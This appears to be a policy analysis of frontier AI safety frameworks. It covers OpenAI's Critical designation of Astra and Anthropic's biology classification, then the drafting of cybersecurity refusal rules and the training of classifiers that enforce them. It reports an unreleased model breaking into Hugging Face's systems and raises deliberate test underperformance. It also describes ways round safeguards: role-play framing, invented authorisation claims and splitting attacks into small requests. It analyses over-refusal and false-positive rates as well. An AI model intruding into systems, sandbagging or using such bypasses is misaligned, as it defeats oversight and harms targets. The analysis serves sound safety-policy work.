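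The cut-offs for Critical rest on less evidence. These tests measure how well a model predicts the results of biological experiments, and OpenAI does not report human scores for them. For predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI chose a cut-off of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's better version scored 0.40. For predicting which viruses can enter which cells, OpenAI used the same process to set a cut-off of 0.75, and Astra's better version scored 0.45. For a third test, about how viruses and their hosts evolve together, OpenAI also used a statistical baseline built from mutations that keep recurring. Astra scored below that cut-off too. OpenAI calls these cut-offs preliminary and expects to change them. They partly reflect what performance would worry the experts surveyed, because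 nobody has observed how much a score of 0.60 would help someone design a pathogen.

Astra came closest to the cut-off on a fourth test, where the task is to predict which variants of a gene-delivery virus will assemble properly. It scored 0.528, and the cut-off is 0.600. A simple free model scores 0.288, so Astra covered about three quarters of the distance from that baseline to the cut-off. Nobody knows how harm rises with the score, so this doesn't mean Astra has three quarters of a dangerous ability. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529, so there is no sign that models are getting closer to the cut-off.

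The near miss does show how much depends on the cut-off. If OpenAI's advisers had preferred 0.50, both models would have crossed it with the same abilities. OpenAI also treats every test result as a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs could raise the score. A result this close is a good reason to repeat the test with more effort and to start preparing safeguards. OpenAI has begun preparing safeguards in biology. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders and is developing four scenarios for models that might reach Critical.

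### The decision on Astra's cyber capabilities

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On the basis of this uncertainty alone, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

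OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then, it had stopped some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the precautionary classification and partly because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

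Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered more evidence by having its own experts test Astra on hardened versions of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and were not allowed to suggest ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. When the experts discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's defences, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which it did in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours.

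Irregular, an outside firm that OpenAI brought in, found mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In some of these, Astra used previously unknown flaws to attack browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. It was also less reliable at evading detection, where its success rate averaged 52%, than at finding and exploiting flaws, where it averaged 100% on Irregular's smaller tasks.

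On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it began the release, having judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough.

The evidence for independence from human help is strong, although a strict reader might count the request to adapt the browser attack as intervention. The evidence for "many" and "hardened" is thinner. OpenAI's own experts tested two products. If "hardened" means the best-defended systems, Irregular's finding counts against the claim. If it means widely used products with their normal defences switched on, the browser and the operating system qualify, and Irregular's results add several other kinds of product. The gap between the two sets of results may be due to differences in the tests, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without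 the public internet.

OpenAI's summary of the threshold is looser than the definition. It replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step" and omits the requirement about all severity levels. The designation is defensible, but it depends on a generous reading of the wording. The opposite finding, that Astra was clearly below Critical, would have been hard to defend. The 7 August decision mattered more for the safeguards during development, because OpenAI had already tightened them before it settled whether Astra was Critical.

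### Precaution at Anthropic

Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed its CB-1 biological threshold. It had already treated weaker models, such as Sonnet 4.6, as having CB-1 capabilities, so it did the same for Claude Opus 5 and applied the same kinds of protection. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible. Anthropic reached a definite conclusion that Opus 5 does not cross its other biological threshold, CB-2.

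Anthropic bases its conclusion that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2 on a comparison with Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, but Anthropic has other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger in this field. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5. Anthropic also treated the two thresholds differently, since it applied the CB-1 protections on the basis of doubt but relied on its own judgement that the model fell short of CB-2.

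Part of the difference is probably the effort that the protections require. Anthropic points out that when it has already put in place the protections a threshold calls for, whether a model has crossed that threshold matters less, and Anthropic may discuss the question in less detail. The protections for CB-1 already exist, so extending them to one more model takes little effort. Stronger protections for CB-2 would take more, but the harm from a new weapon could also be greater, which is a reason to act even when the chance of that harm is smaller.

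### Weighing the cost of being wrong

A simple rule makes this reasoning explicit. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, L the average loss if a model has crossed and nobody guards it, and e the share of that loss that the safeguards avert. Leaving the model unguarded has an expected cost of pL. Guarding it costs C + p(1 − e)L. Guarding is cheaper when

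p > C / (eL).

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose safeguards cost 20 units and an unguarded crossing causes 1,000 units of harm. If the safeguards avert all the harm, the developer should act when p, the probability of a crossing, is above 20/1,000, or 2%. If they avert only 80%, it should act when p is above 20/800, or 2.5%. The threshold stays low even with imperfect safeguards because the possible harm is 50 times their cost. A developer that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would act far too late.

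C includes computing power, delay, and the legitimate work that the safeguards block. L is the average harm over all cases in which a model crosses the threshold, including the many in which nobody manages to misuse it. If one unguarded crossing in a hundred caused 100,000 units of harm and the rest caused none, L would be 1,000.

The rule also shows what a further test is worth. Suppose p is 10% and the safeguards avert all the harm. Leaving the model unguarded has an expected cost of 100 units and guarding it costs 20, so the developer should guard it. Now suppose a test costing 5 units would reveal for certain whether the model has crossed the threshold. The developer would then need the safeguards only one time in ten, so the expected cost of testing first is 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 units. This is 13 units less than guarding the model without testing, and the test would be worth running at any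 cost up to 18 units.

Real tests are never decisive. Suppose this one misses one crossing in ten but never raises a false alarm. The expected loss is then 5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 16.8, which is only slightly better than guarding the model without a test. If the test misses more than about 13% of crossings, using it is worse than guarding without it. So if a model might fail a test on purpose, or evaluators have put too little effort into running it, the results are a poor reason to remove safeguards, though they may be a good reason to add them.

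Tests also take time. If a year of safeguards costs 20 units and the test takes three months, a cautious developer can keep the safeguards on until the result arrives. The test costs 5 and the first three months of safeguards cost another 5. One time in ten, the developer also spends 15 on safeguards for the rest of the year, which brings the expected total to 11.5. This is more than the 7 expected if the result were immediate, but still well below the 20 for a full year of safeguards without testing. OpenAI also tightened controls on Astra before running more tests. Those tests confirmed the suspicion, and the controls stayed.

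### Objections to acting on precaution

The rule can work with rough estimates because it needs only enough precision to show which side of the line a model is on. Critics can object that the probabilities are invented, since no test produced the figure of 10%, and Righetti's central estimate of deaths from bioterrorism could also be wrong by a factor of ten. But in the example, someone who believes that p is between 5% and 30% should act anywhere in that range. If L were 100 instead of 1,000, the line would move to 20%, which is inside the range, and the rule would give no clear answer. The developer would then know that a better estimate of harm is worth paying for. Refusing to choose a number doesn't avoid the problem, since releasing a model without safeguards implies a belief that p is below the line. There is a real danger that staff will adjust the figures until they produce the answer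 management wants. Writing the figures down before the tests would make that harder, and OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance.

A precaution may also never end. Anthropic treated earlier models as CB-1 without being sure, and has since applied the label to each more capable model. This is partly reasonable, because p should rise as models improve. But a developer with safeguards in place has little reason to pay for a trial that might show they are unnecessary, especially when much of the burden falls on biologists whose legitimate questions go unanswered. OpenAI at least says that further laboratory trials could change its biological classification of Astra. A better policy would also set a deadline for the company to run the trials or explain why it has not. Companies do sometimes loosen restrictions. With Opus 5, which is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, Anthropic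 began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

The most serious objection is that companies can rewrite their thresholds as their models approach them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August, just as Astra neared the Critical threshold. Under the original version, as the Carnegie Endowment summarised it, OpenAI could not continue developing a model whose risk was still Critical after safeguards. An earlier revision, in 2025, dropped the Low and Medium levels and, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, removed persuasion from the framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a 2025 commentary, defends the dropped levels because they helped readers judge how dangerous a model was, even though they triggered little action. OpenAI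 now publishes scores beside their cut-offs, which replaces some of that information.

Companies do need to be able to correct thresholds that they wrote before anyone had seen the models. The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to Astra in September had the same two conditions as the April 2025 version, apart from the words "tool-augmented", but the consequences of reaching it were much less settled. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary from 2025, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. It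 continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls and, according to OpenAI, restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before the designation.

OpenAI could reply, on a fair reading of the text, that the halt applied only to models it had found to be Critical, and that by September it had built and described suitable safeguards. But then the company decided what Critical required when it already had a Critical model and was preparing a release, which is when the pressure to accept weaker requirements was greatest. One remedy would be to judge each model by the version in force when its training began and apply any new wording only to later models. The company would have to explain any exception publicly.

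Finally, developers judge themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is internal, the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a committee of the company's own board oversees the result. Even a developer acting in good faith can make mistakes. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

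In OpenAI's defence, it gave Astra the stricter classification to its own disadvantage and published Irregular's contrary finding alongside its own results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and confirms that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Some laws now also affect these frameworks, and a separate OpenAI document (2026) describes how the company's practices fit the laws of California and the European Union.

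Outsiders still cannot check the most important judgement, whether the safeguards are good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August, a week after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies may have been right, since their models and protections differ. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, because some details could help attackers. A reviewer would need confidential access to the full report to test the company's conclusion.

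## Writing the line between allowed and forbidden help

A company that has decided to put safeguards on a model still has to write down which requests the safeguards should stop. Lawmakers face the same drafting problem. They can decide in advance what the law requires by writing a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, or they can write a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed," and leave a court to decide after the event what it required.

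In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) compares how much effort rules and standards take. Rules are usually harder to write, since someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards are harder to use, since people have to guess what a court would accept, and every court has to work out the answer again. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

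A precise rule is therefore worth writing when people will apply it often. If a rule costs F to write and saves s each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after F/s uses. Suppose writing and testing a precise rule costs $1 million and saves one cent per request. A service with 10 million requests a day would recover the cost in ten days, after 100 million requests. A team that reviews 50 applications a week for trusted access would need 50,000 applications, or about 19 years, to recover it, even if the rule saved $20 of staff time per application. That team would do better with a standard such as "a credible professional need".

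Language models weaken this argument, because they can apply a vague standard in seconds for very little money. But they don't always apply it consistently. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage that differ only in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. When wording decides the outcome like this, legitimate users can't predict which requests will be refused, and attackers can get past a refusal by rewording the request.

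A long policy can still be imprecise. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow distinguishes how much detail a law contains from when someone supplies that detail. Anthropic's list of blocked uses for Fable 5 is long and detailed, but one entry is a standard because it covers vulnerabilities "not easily found by other widely available models". Applying it requires comparing models, and the result can change with each release.

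Even a precise rule gets some cases wrong because it rests on a generalisation, as the philosopher of law Schauer (1991) explains in *Playing by the Rules*. In a review of the book, DeCew uses the examples of speed and drinking age. Driving above 55 mph is often dangerous but not always, so a speed limit also prohibits some safe driving. A ban on alcohol for people under 21 does not cover older people who can't drink responsibly. Schauer does not count such errors as defects. If people could set a rule aside whenever it failed to serve its purpose, they would be following the purpose, and the rule itself would not affect their decisions.

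Software makes these errors more serious. A police officer can let a driver speed to a hospital, but a classifier blocks any request it flags, however good the reason, unless someone has written an exception. If a service gets 10 million requests a day, a rule that wrongly blocks one in a thousand blocks 10,000 of them. Attackers also look for harmful requests that the rule wrongly allows, and they keep using the ones they find.

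### What a line can depend on

Topic is the easiest feature of a request to detect. A classifier can recognise a question about malware far more easily than it can predict what the user will do with the answer. Banning a whole topic makes sense where hardly anyone has a legitimate need for help with it, but in cybersecurity a ban would block far too much legitimate work. Anthropic counts taking malware apart to study it, asking about historical vulnerabilities and security training as benign uses of Fable 5, and a topic ban would stop all of them.

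The type of task is a better guide to harm than the topic. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, illustrate this with four requests about the same private code, in which a user asks the model to check for syntax errors, look for common security weaknesses, write exploits for any it finds, and finally find targets on the internet and attack them. The topic hardly changes after the first request, but the share of an attack that the model performs rises from almost nothing to nearly everything. The researchers' experts disagreed only slightly about this share. However, the type of task doesn't reliably separate a tester with permission from an intruder, because both need many of the same steps.

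A general explanation leaves an attacker with most of the work, which is a reason to draw the line by level of detail. Anthropic allows high-level descriptions of cyber activity on Fable 5 and blocks the automatic generation of exploits. But an explanation has no natural point at which it becomes instructions, and a user can get from one to the other through follow-up questions. The rule therefore needs an observable cutoff, such as code that runs.

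Irregular's 2024 essay favoured drawing the line by technical difficulty. Knowledge up to undergraduate level is easy to find elsewhere, so a model that supplies it adds little risk. Fewer people need expert techniques, and most of them work for known organisations that can pass an identity check. Irregular therefore recommended some form of verification for dual-use techniques above a certain difficulty. The later framework by Linder and colleagues also considers difficulty but counts it both for and against helping, because an expert-level answer also helps defenders who lack expertise. A cut-off based on difficulty alone would deny these defenders help where they need it most, and it would miss easy attacks. The cloud storage request, for example, is to find files that seem to contain passwords, copy them and delete the activity logs. The experts rated this as work for someone with one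 to three years' experience, yet it could lead to a serious breach.

Scale matters because harm grows with the number of systems attacked. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, bans automated tools for breaking into many systems without authorisation. But a large company may need to test thousands of its own machines, and an attacker can break into those machines one at a time.

The target can change the risk of an otherwise identical task. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Three established frameworks for describing attacks classify the requests identically, but the experts rated the Windows request as low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request as medium-risk and quite uncommon. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*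 (2026) proposes that models should always refuse to help attack systems in government, healthcare, power and transport. Such attacks could cause severe harm, but hospitals and power companies also need people to test their defences. In the paper's tests of current models, refusals depended almost entirely on the wording of a request and hardly at all on the system the model was acting on. Users could also disguise the target.

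Authorisation separates a security test from a break-in, but a model can't see a contract. If nobody checks a claim of authorisation, anyone can invent it as easily as any other stated purpose. In the same tests, claims of permission phrased as a professional tester would phrase them were very effective at getting models to comply with harmful requests.

The age of a vulnerability is easier to establish, because public databases record when each flaw became known. Irregular suggests refusing exploit scripts only for new flaws, a rule that also needs no rewriting as time passes. However, this rule would deny scripts to defenders in the first days after an announcement, when they are busiest. Old flaws also remain dangerous on equipment that owners rarely update.

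Because every feature fails in some cases, Linder and colleagues combine five: the share of the attack that the model performs, the harm if the attack succeeds, the technical difficulty, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users make such a request. A company can arrange these in a decision tree. The researchers' strictest example uses only two features and allows a request if its risk is low and its benefit to defenders is at least moderate.

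The experts' ratings show how easily a short rule misfires. The Windows request is low-risk and quite common, but the experts rated its benefit to defenders as negligible, so the strict rule forbids it. They gave the same rating to converting image files from one format to another, so the strict rule, read literally, forbids that too. A cybersecurity rule therefore has to start by stating that it applies only to cybersecurity requests.

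### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic redrew one such line when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model's safeguards followed those of Fable 5, except that any user could now search source code for vulnerabilities. They still blocked the same search in compiled binaries. Source code is the text programmers write, and a compiled binary is the version a computer runs. Makers of closed software sell the binary and keep the source code private.

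Anthropic reasons that looking for bugs in source code is a core part of writing secure software, while looking for them in binaries is more often an attacker's technique. A company's developers have the source code of its products, while an attacker often has only the binary. Whether the file is source code or a binary is therefore evidence about who is asking, and a classifier can detect this without relying on the user's claims.

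In Anthropic's tests with the safeguards off, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets across 228 open-source projects, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but it produced only 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13. On known Firefox flaws, it built a full exploit in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. So Anthropic opened flaw finding, at which Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5, to ordinary users but kept exploit writing, at which it is weaker, closed to them. This makes sense if finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers, as Anthropic believes. The model's weakness at writing exploits is less reassuring by itself, because an attacker can find a flaw with Opus 5 and write the exploit by other means.

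The rule wrongly blocks people with good reasons to examine a binary. A hospital may depend on a program whose maker has gone out of business, or a company may want to check software before installing it. Anthropic acknowledges these cases and offers exemptions through its verification programme. The rule also overlaps with malware analysis, which Anthropic counts as benign and which usually begins with a binary. The classifier has to distinguish an analyst who wants to know what a program does from someone who wants to know how to break it.

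The rule permits help to attackers who have the source code. Anyone can download open-source software, and many commercial products contain it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that the rule favours those who share only compiled binaries. Their products get some protection from attackers using the model, while both attackers and defenders can use it on open-source projects. But open-source projects also gain the most from the change, since any volunteer can look for flaws and report them. This benefit is a better argument for the rule than the assumption that anyone with the source code is a defender.

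In one benchmark run, the new safeguards on Opus 5 interfered much less often than those on Fable 5. The benchmark, FrontierBench, consists of 74 difficult tasks in science and engineering, such as physics simulation and computational biology. Classifiers flagged 5% of Opus 5's calls and affected 4% of its attempts, compared with 42% of calls and 26% of attempts for Fable 5. Flagged calls therefore fell by 88% and affected attempts by 85%. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, and it triggered no classifiers. According to thezvi, Anthropic also gave 85% as the overall reduction in its release announcement.

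The whole fall can't be attributed to the source-code rule, because FrontierBench is not a cybersecurity test and Anthropic does not break the flags down by subject. Fable 5 also has a stricter boundary in biology, which probably accounts for some of its flags. Because the tasks are ordinary technical work, the figures measure false positives and don't show how many attacks the classifiers miss.

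In a second, more relevant comparison, Anthropic had a language model grade a sample of real requests to find vulnerabilities. Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer of the searches in source code than Fable 5 did, but only slightly fewer of those in binaries. It also blocked far less purely defensive work, such as repairing known flaws, even though neither model's rule forbids that. This is probably because there is a safety margin around the line, and fewer repairs fell inside it after Anthropic moved the line away from source code. Changing one clause can therefore greatly affect requests that the clause doesn't mention.

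### One rule in three versions

Suppose a developer wants a cybersecurity rule for a capable model. It could write any of these:

- **Topic ban:** "Do not help with hacking, exploits or software vulnerabilities."
- **Intent test:** "Help with security work unless the user intends harm."
- **Task, target and authorisation:** "Explain weaknesses and search source code for anyone. Write an exploit only for a user whose permission to test the target we have confirmed. Run it only on systems which that permission covers."

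The table applies each version to the same six requests. All six come from ordinary accounts the company has not verified, and the model sees only the request, not who sent it.

| Request | Who sends it | Topic ban | Intent test | Task, target and authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain how a well-known type of flaw works | A student | Refuse (wrong) | Help | Help |
| 2. Find flaws in this source code | The developer who wrote it | Refuse (wrong) | Help | Help |
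| 3. Find flaws in this open-source code | An attacker whose target uses it | Refuse | Help (wrong) | Help (wrong) |
| 4. Write an exploit for last week's flaw, for a test my client has approved | A tester with permission | Refuse (wrong) | Help | Refuse (wrong) |
| 5. The same request in the same words | An intruder | Refuse | Help (wrong) | Refuse |
| 6. Run this exploit on 300 of my employer's servers | An intruder with a list of strangers' servers | Refuse | Help (wrong) | Refuse |

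The topic ban wrongly forbids help with three requests. The intent test wrongly allows help with three, because no sender admits to a harmful purpose. The third version wrongly forbids one and wrongly allows another. No wording can correct both mistakes if the rule is applied to the text of the request alone, because requests 4 and 5 are identical and 2 and 3 nearly are. The company can correct the mistake on request 4 by confirming that the tester has permission.

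A count of mistakes gives each one equal weight, so it helps to include how often each kind of request arrives. If 10,000 such requests arrived, 6,000 might be like the first, 3,900 like the second, 10 like the third, 80 like the fourth, 8 like the fifth and 2 like the sixth. The topic ban would block 9,980 legitimate requests to stop 20 harmful ones. The intent test would block no requests and let all 20 harmful ones through. The third version would block 80 legitimate requests and let 10 harmful ones through.

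These invented figures also show why the third version treats the two tasks differently. There are 390 legitimate source-code searches for every harmful one, so allowing source-code searches is right unless the average harmful search does more than 390 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. For exploits the ratio is only 10 to 1, and the harm per request is probably greater. A developer with real traffic data could substitute its own numbers. If it found that almost nobody with bad intentions asks for exploits, it should allow that task too.

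The versions also give the decision to different people, which fits Schauer's view of rules as a way of dividing power among decision-makers. Under the topic ban, the policy writer decides everything. The intent test in effect leaves the decision to the user, who chooses what to tell the model. Under the third version, the policy writer decides about tasks, and staff who check permissions decide about people.

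### Definitions, borderline cases and a default

The third version is still too vague for engineers to build a classifier from, because "exploit" could mean anything from an input that crashes a program to a tool that takes over a computer. ExploitBench, the browser test on which GPT-6 Astra got full marks, divides that range into 16 steps. A developer who wants to confirm a flaw usually needs only the first few, while an intruder needs the last. A fuller draft might read as follows.

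1. *Scope.* This rule covers requests to find, use or repair weaknesses in computer systems. It does not cover other work with code or files.
2. *Open to everyone.* Explaining known kinds of weakness, searching source code, repairing flaws, and writing an input that crashes a program to show that a flaw exists.
3. *Open to verified users.* Writing a working exploit, searching a compiled program for flaws, and running an exploit. The work must stay within the permission that we have confirmed.
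4. *Open to nobody.* Creating ransomware or other destructive malware, and attacking live systems that control power, water, transport or medical care. Verified users may test copies of such systems.
5. *Conflicts.* If a request falls under more than one clause, the stricter clause applies.

The rule uses three defined terms. *Source code* is program text as its authors wrote it, so code a tool has reconstructed from a binary counts as compiled code. A *working exploit* is code, or a complete set of instructions, that uses a flaw to gain access or control. The *target* is the system the work would affect, whatever name or address the user gives for it.

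*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* proposes an absolute refusal. Clause 4 is narrower because a hospital can test a copy of its system without putting patients at risk. The clause is still over-restrictive, since it forbids some legitimate tests on live equipment, but a mistake on that equipment could kill someone even if the tester had permission.

Borderline examples give the remaining vague words a fixed meaning in advance and take less work than further clauses:

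- A developer wants to check that her repair works. The model may write an input that used to crash the program (clause 2). If she wants the full exploit, she needs verification (clause 3).
- An analyst asks what a suspicious program does. He wants to understand it and is not looking for a weakness to use, so the request is outside the rule.
- A user pastes in the readable code that a website sends to every visitor and asks for flaws. Clause 2 allows this even though the site belongs to someone else. Testing the live site falls under clause 3.
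- A hospital engineer wants to examine a compiled program whose maker no longer exists. Clause 3 applies, and she has to wait for verification. The drafters know that this outcome is unfair to her and accept it.

The last example is worth writing down because it records a known error. A reviewer who later sees the complaint can tell that the classifier worked as intended and that any fix has to be made to the rule.

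Some requests will still be unclear, and the rule needs a default for them. Anthropic chose a strict default for Fable 5, requiring a request to look very clearly safe to get past the classifier. A strict default makes sense for clause 4, where one error could be disastrous. But applying it to every request would undo much of clause 2, because many ordinary questions about code are vague. A better default depends on what is unclear. If it's unclear whether a request falls under clause 2 or outside the rule, the model should help. If it's unclear whether clause 3 or 4 applies, the model should ask which system is involved and what the finished work should do. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the model should give only the help that clause 2 allows.

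### Harmless steps that add up

All of these clauses apply to one request at a time, so an attacker can get around them by dividing the work. If a rule restricts any request that supplies more than a fifth of an attack, someone who splits the attack into six equal parts stays under the limit each time. If the company lowers the limit to a tenth, eleven parts are enough. As the parts get smaller, they soon look like ordinary programming. Irregular pointed out in 2024 that a port scanner, a tool that checks which services on a computer accept connections, is just a simple loop combined with code that opens a connection.

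Linder and colleagues accept that their framework has this weakness. They cite the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of 2025 as evidence that many requests, each contributing little, can add up to a powerful attack. They conclude that judging single requests is necessary but not sufficient.

It makes sense to combine a user's requests only when they concern the same target, which a sixth clause can do: *Judge a request together with the user's earlier requests about the same target. If together they amount to work under clause 3 or 4, that clause applies.* Combining all requests would put any busy security professional over the limit within weeks. This wording keeps a developer's checks of different programs separate, but combines a user's requests to map a network, find its weak points and write code to get in.

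To enforce the clause, the company has to keep records of conversations for longer and search them, which many customers will dislike. The classifier also has to recognise when two requests concern the same target, even if the user describes it differently. Attackers can spread the work over several accounts. Anthropic forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts, but its staff first have to notice it. No developer can see requests sent to a competitor's model. The clause will therefore catch careless attackers more often than skilled ones, who are responsible for much of the harm.

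Irregular also suggested using the length and pattern of a user's history. A new account that immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques is more worrying than one with a long record of defensive research. History is useful for deciding which accounts staff should look at first. It would be weaker as a condition in the rule itself, because it penalises newcomers and a patient attacker can build up a respectable record.

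### Intent that nobody can check

Linder and colleagues leave stated intent out of their framework because nobody can reliably tell a user's true intent from a request. They are right to leave out stated good intentions, which anyone can claim.

A stated harmful purpose is stronger evidence of intent than a stated good one. Suppose that 1% of the people who send a certain request intend harm, that one in 20 of them says so, and that only one in 10,000 legitimate users writes something that looks like such an admission. The probability that a person who states a harmful purpose means it is then (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or about 83%, which is too high to ignore. The rule can therefore let a stated harmful purpose turn an allowed request into a refusal, without letting a stated good purpose make a restricted request allowed. A refused sender can come back with a different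 story, but it won't get them help with restricted work.

Models do not yet keep to this reliably. In its general safety tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that failures were concentrated in requests that users presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play, where the model was more willing to produce content it might otherwise have declined. Written instructions can address this by telling the model to judge what the finished text or code would do outside the story. For example, a novel can describe a hacker breaking into a bank without including working code.

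### How much of the rule to publish

Kaplow's point about cost favours publishing the rule, because people can follow a rule only if they can find out what it requires. A security firm that doesn't know a model refuses to search binaries may find out during an emergency. Publication also lets outsiders object to the rule. Anthropic published its detailed lists for Fable 5 partly to invite such criticism, and warned that the classifiers' behaviour might change.

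The same detail can also help people get around the rule. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards assigns higher severity to those that attackers can easily find. A model can also reveal too much when it explains itself. Opus 5 once refused to help with a campaign of fake social media posts, but explained its reasons so fully that the user could have learned how platforms detect such campaigns.

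Drafters can decide what to publish sentence by sentence, by asking whether a detail helps people comply or only helps them avoid detection. Tax authorities publish the tax code but not the signs that lead them to audit someone. Similarly, a developer should publish the tasks it restricts, the definitions, most of the borderline examples, and how to apply for access or contest a block. It should withhold the classifier's cut-off scores, its training examples, and the method for linking requests about the same target. Outside reviewers should see the withheld material in confidence, because a company could otherwise use the need for secrecy as an excuse to hide careless or unfair enforcement.

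How much publication weakens a rule also depends on the kind of rule. If a developer publishes an intent test, attackers learn what to claim and can claim it in their next message. A requirement for confirmed permission remains almost as effective after publication, because attackers still have to get past the person who checks.

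## Turning the written rule into training, filters and sanctions

Before a filter can apply a rule such as "write an exploit only for verified users", engineers must break it into a taxonomy, a list of categories that together cover every request the rule might affect. They then collect examples, label each with its category, and train software to label new requests the same way. The taxonomy also guides the model's own refusals and the sanctions against accounts.

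### Categories and labels

Each category needs a response as well as a definition. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic assigns a different response to each of its four groups of cybersecurity requests, and Fable 5's safeguards allow, monitor or block requests accordingly.

The taxonomy also has to describe what is permitted, because a filter trained only on forbidden chemistry, for example, would probably learn to block harmless chemistry too. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the restricted categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include common medications and high-school chemistry. The paper reports that the permitted categories were essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

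People with expert knowledge then have to agree on which examples belong where. Suppose two security experts separately label 200 requests under the draft cybersecurity rule above, as either open to everyone or restricted to verified users. They agree on 170, or 85%. Some of that agreement is luck, so statisticians use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If one expert labels 70% of requests as open and the other 65%, pₑ is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.56, and κ is 0.29/0.44, or about 0.66. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

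The 30 disagreements are more useful than the score. If they are scattered across the rule, they are probably slips, and most will disappear when each expert looks again. But suppose 24 of them concern code that makes a program reveal part of its memory. The draft restricts code that uses a flaw to gain access or control. One expert thinks reading memory counts as access, and the other doesn't. Both have read the rule carefully, so training the labellers further won't help. The drafters have to decide whether it does, perhaps by adding "or to read data the user has no right to see" to the definition of a working exploit.

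A third labeller could break the ties, but this would hide the problem. The classifier would learn an answer that no policy writer had chosen. If the labels stay mixed, the classifier will tend to give such requests middling scores, and the engineer who sets the cut-off score will settle the question, probably without knowing it.

Test examples need the same care. OpenAI had biology and cybersecurity specialists validate the examples it uses to test its monitors. These include borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and invented conversations for behaviour it has not yet seen.

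### Training a classifier from the written rule

Labelling by hand is slow, and a company has few real attacks to label. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, therefore generate the examples from the rule itself:

1. Policy writers set out the permitted and restricted categories in plain language. The researchers call this document a constitution (it is separate from Anthropic's constitution for Claude's character).
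2. A helpful-only model writes requests for every category, and harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Engineers add a pool of ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

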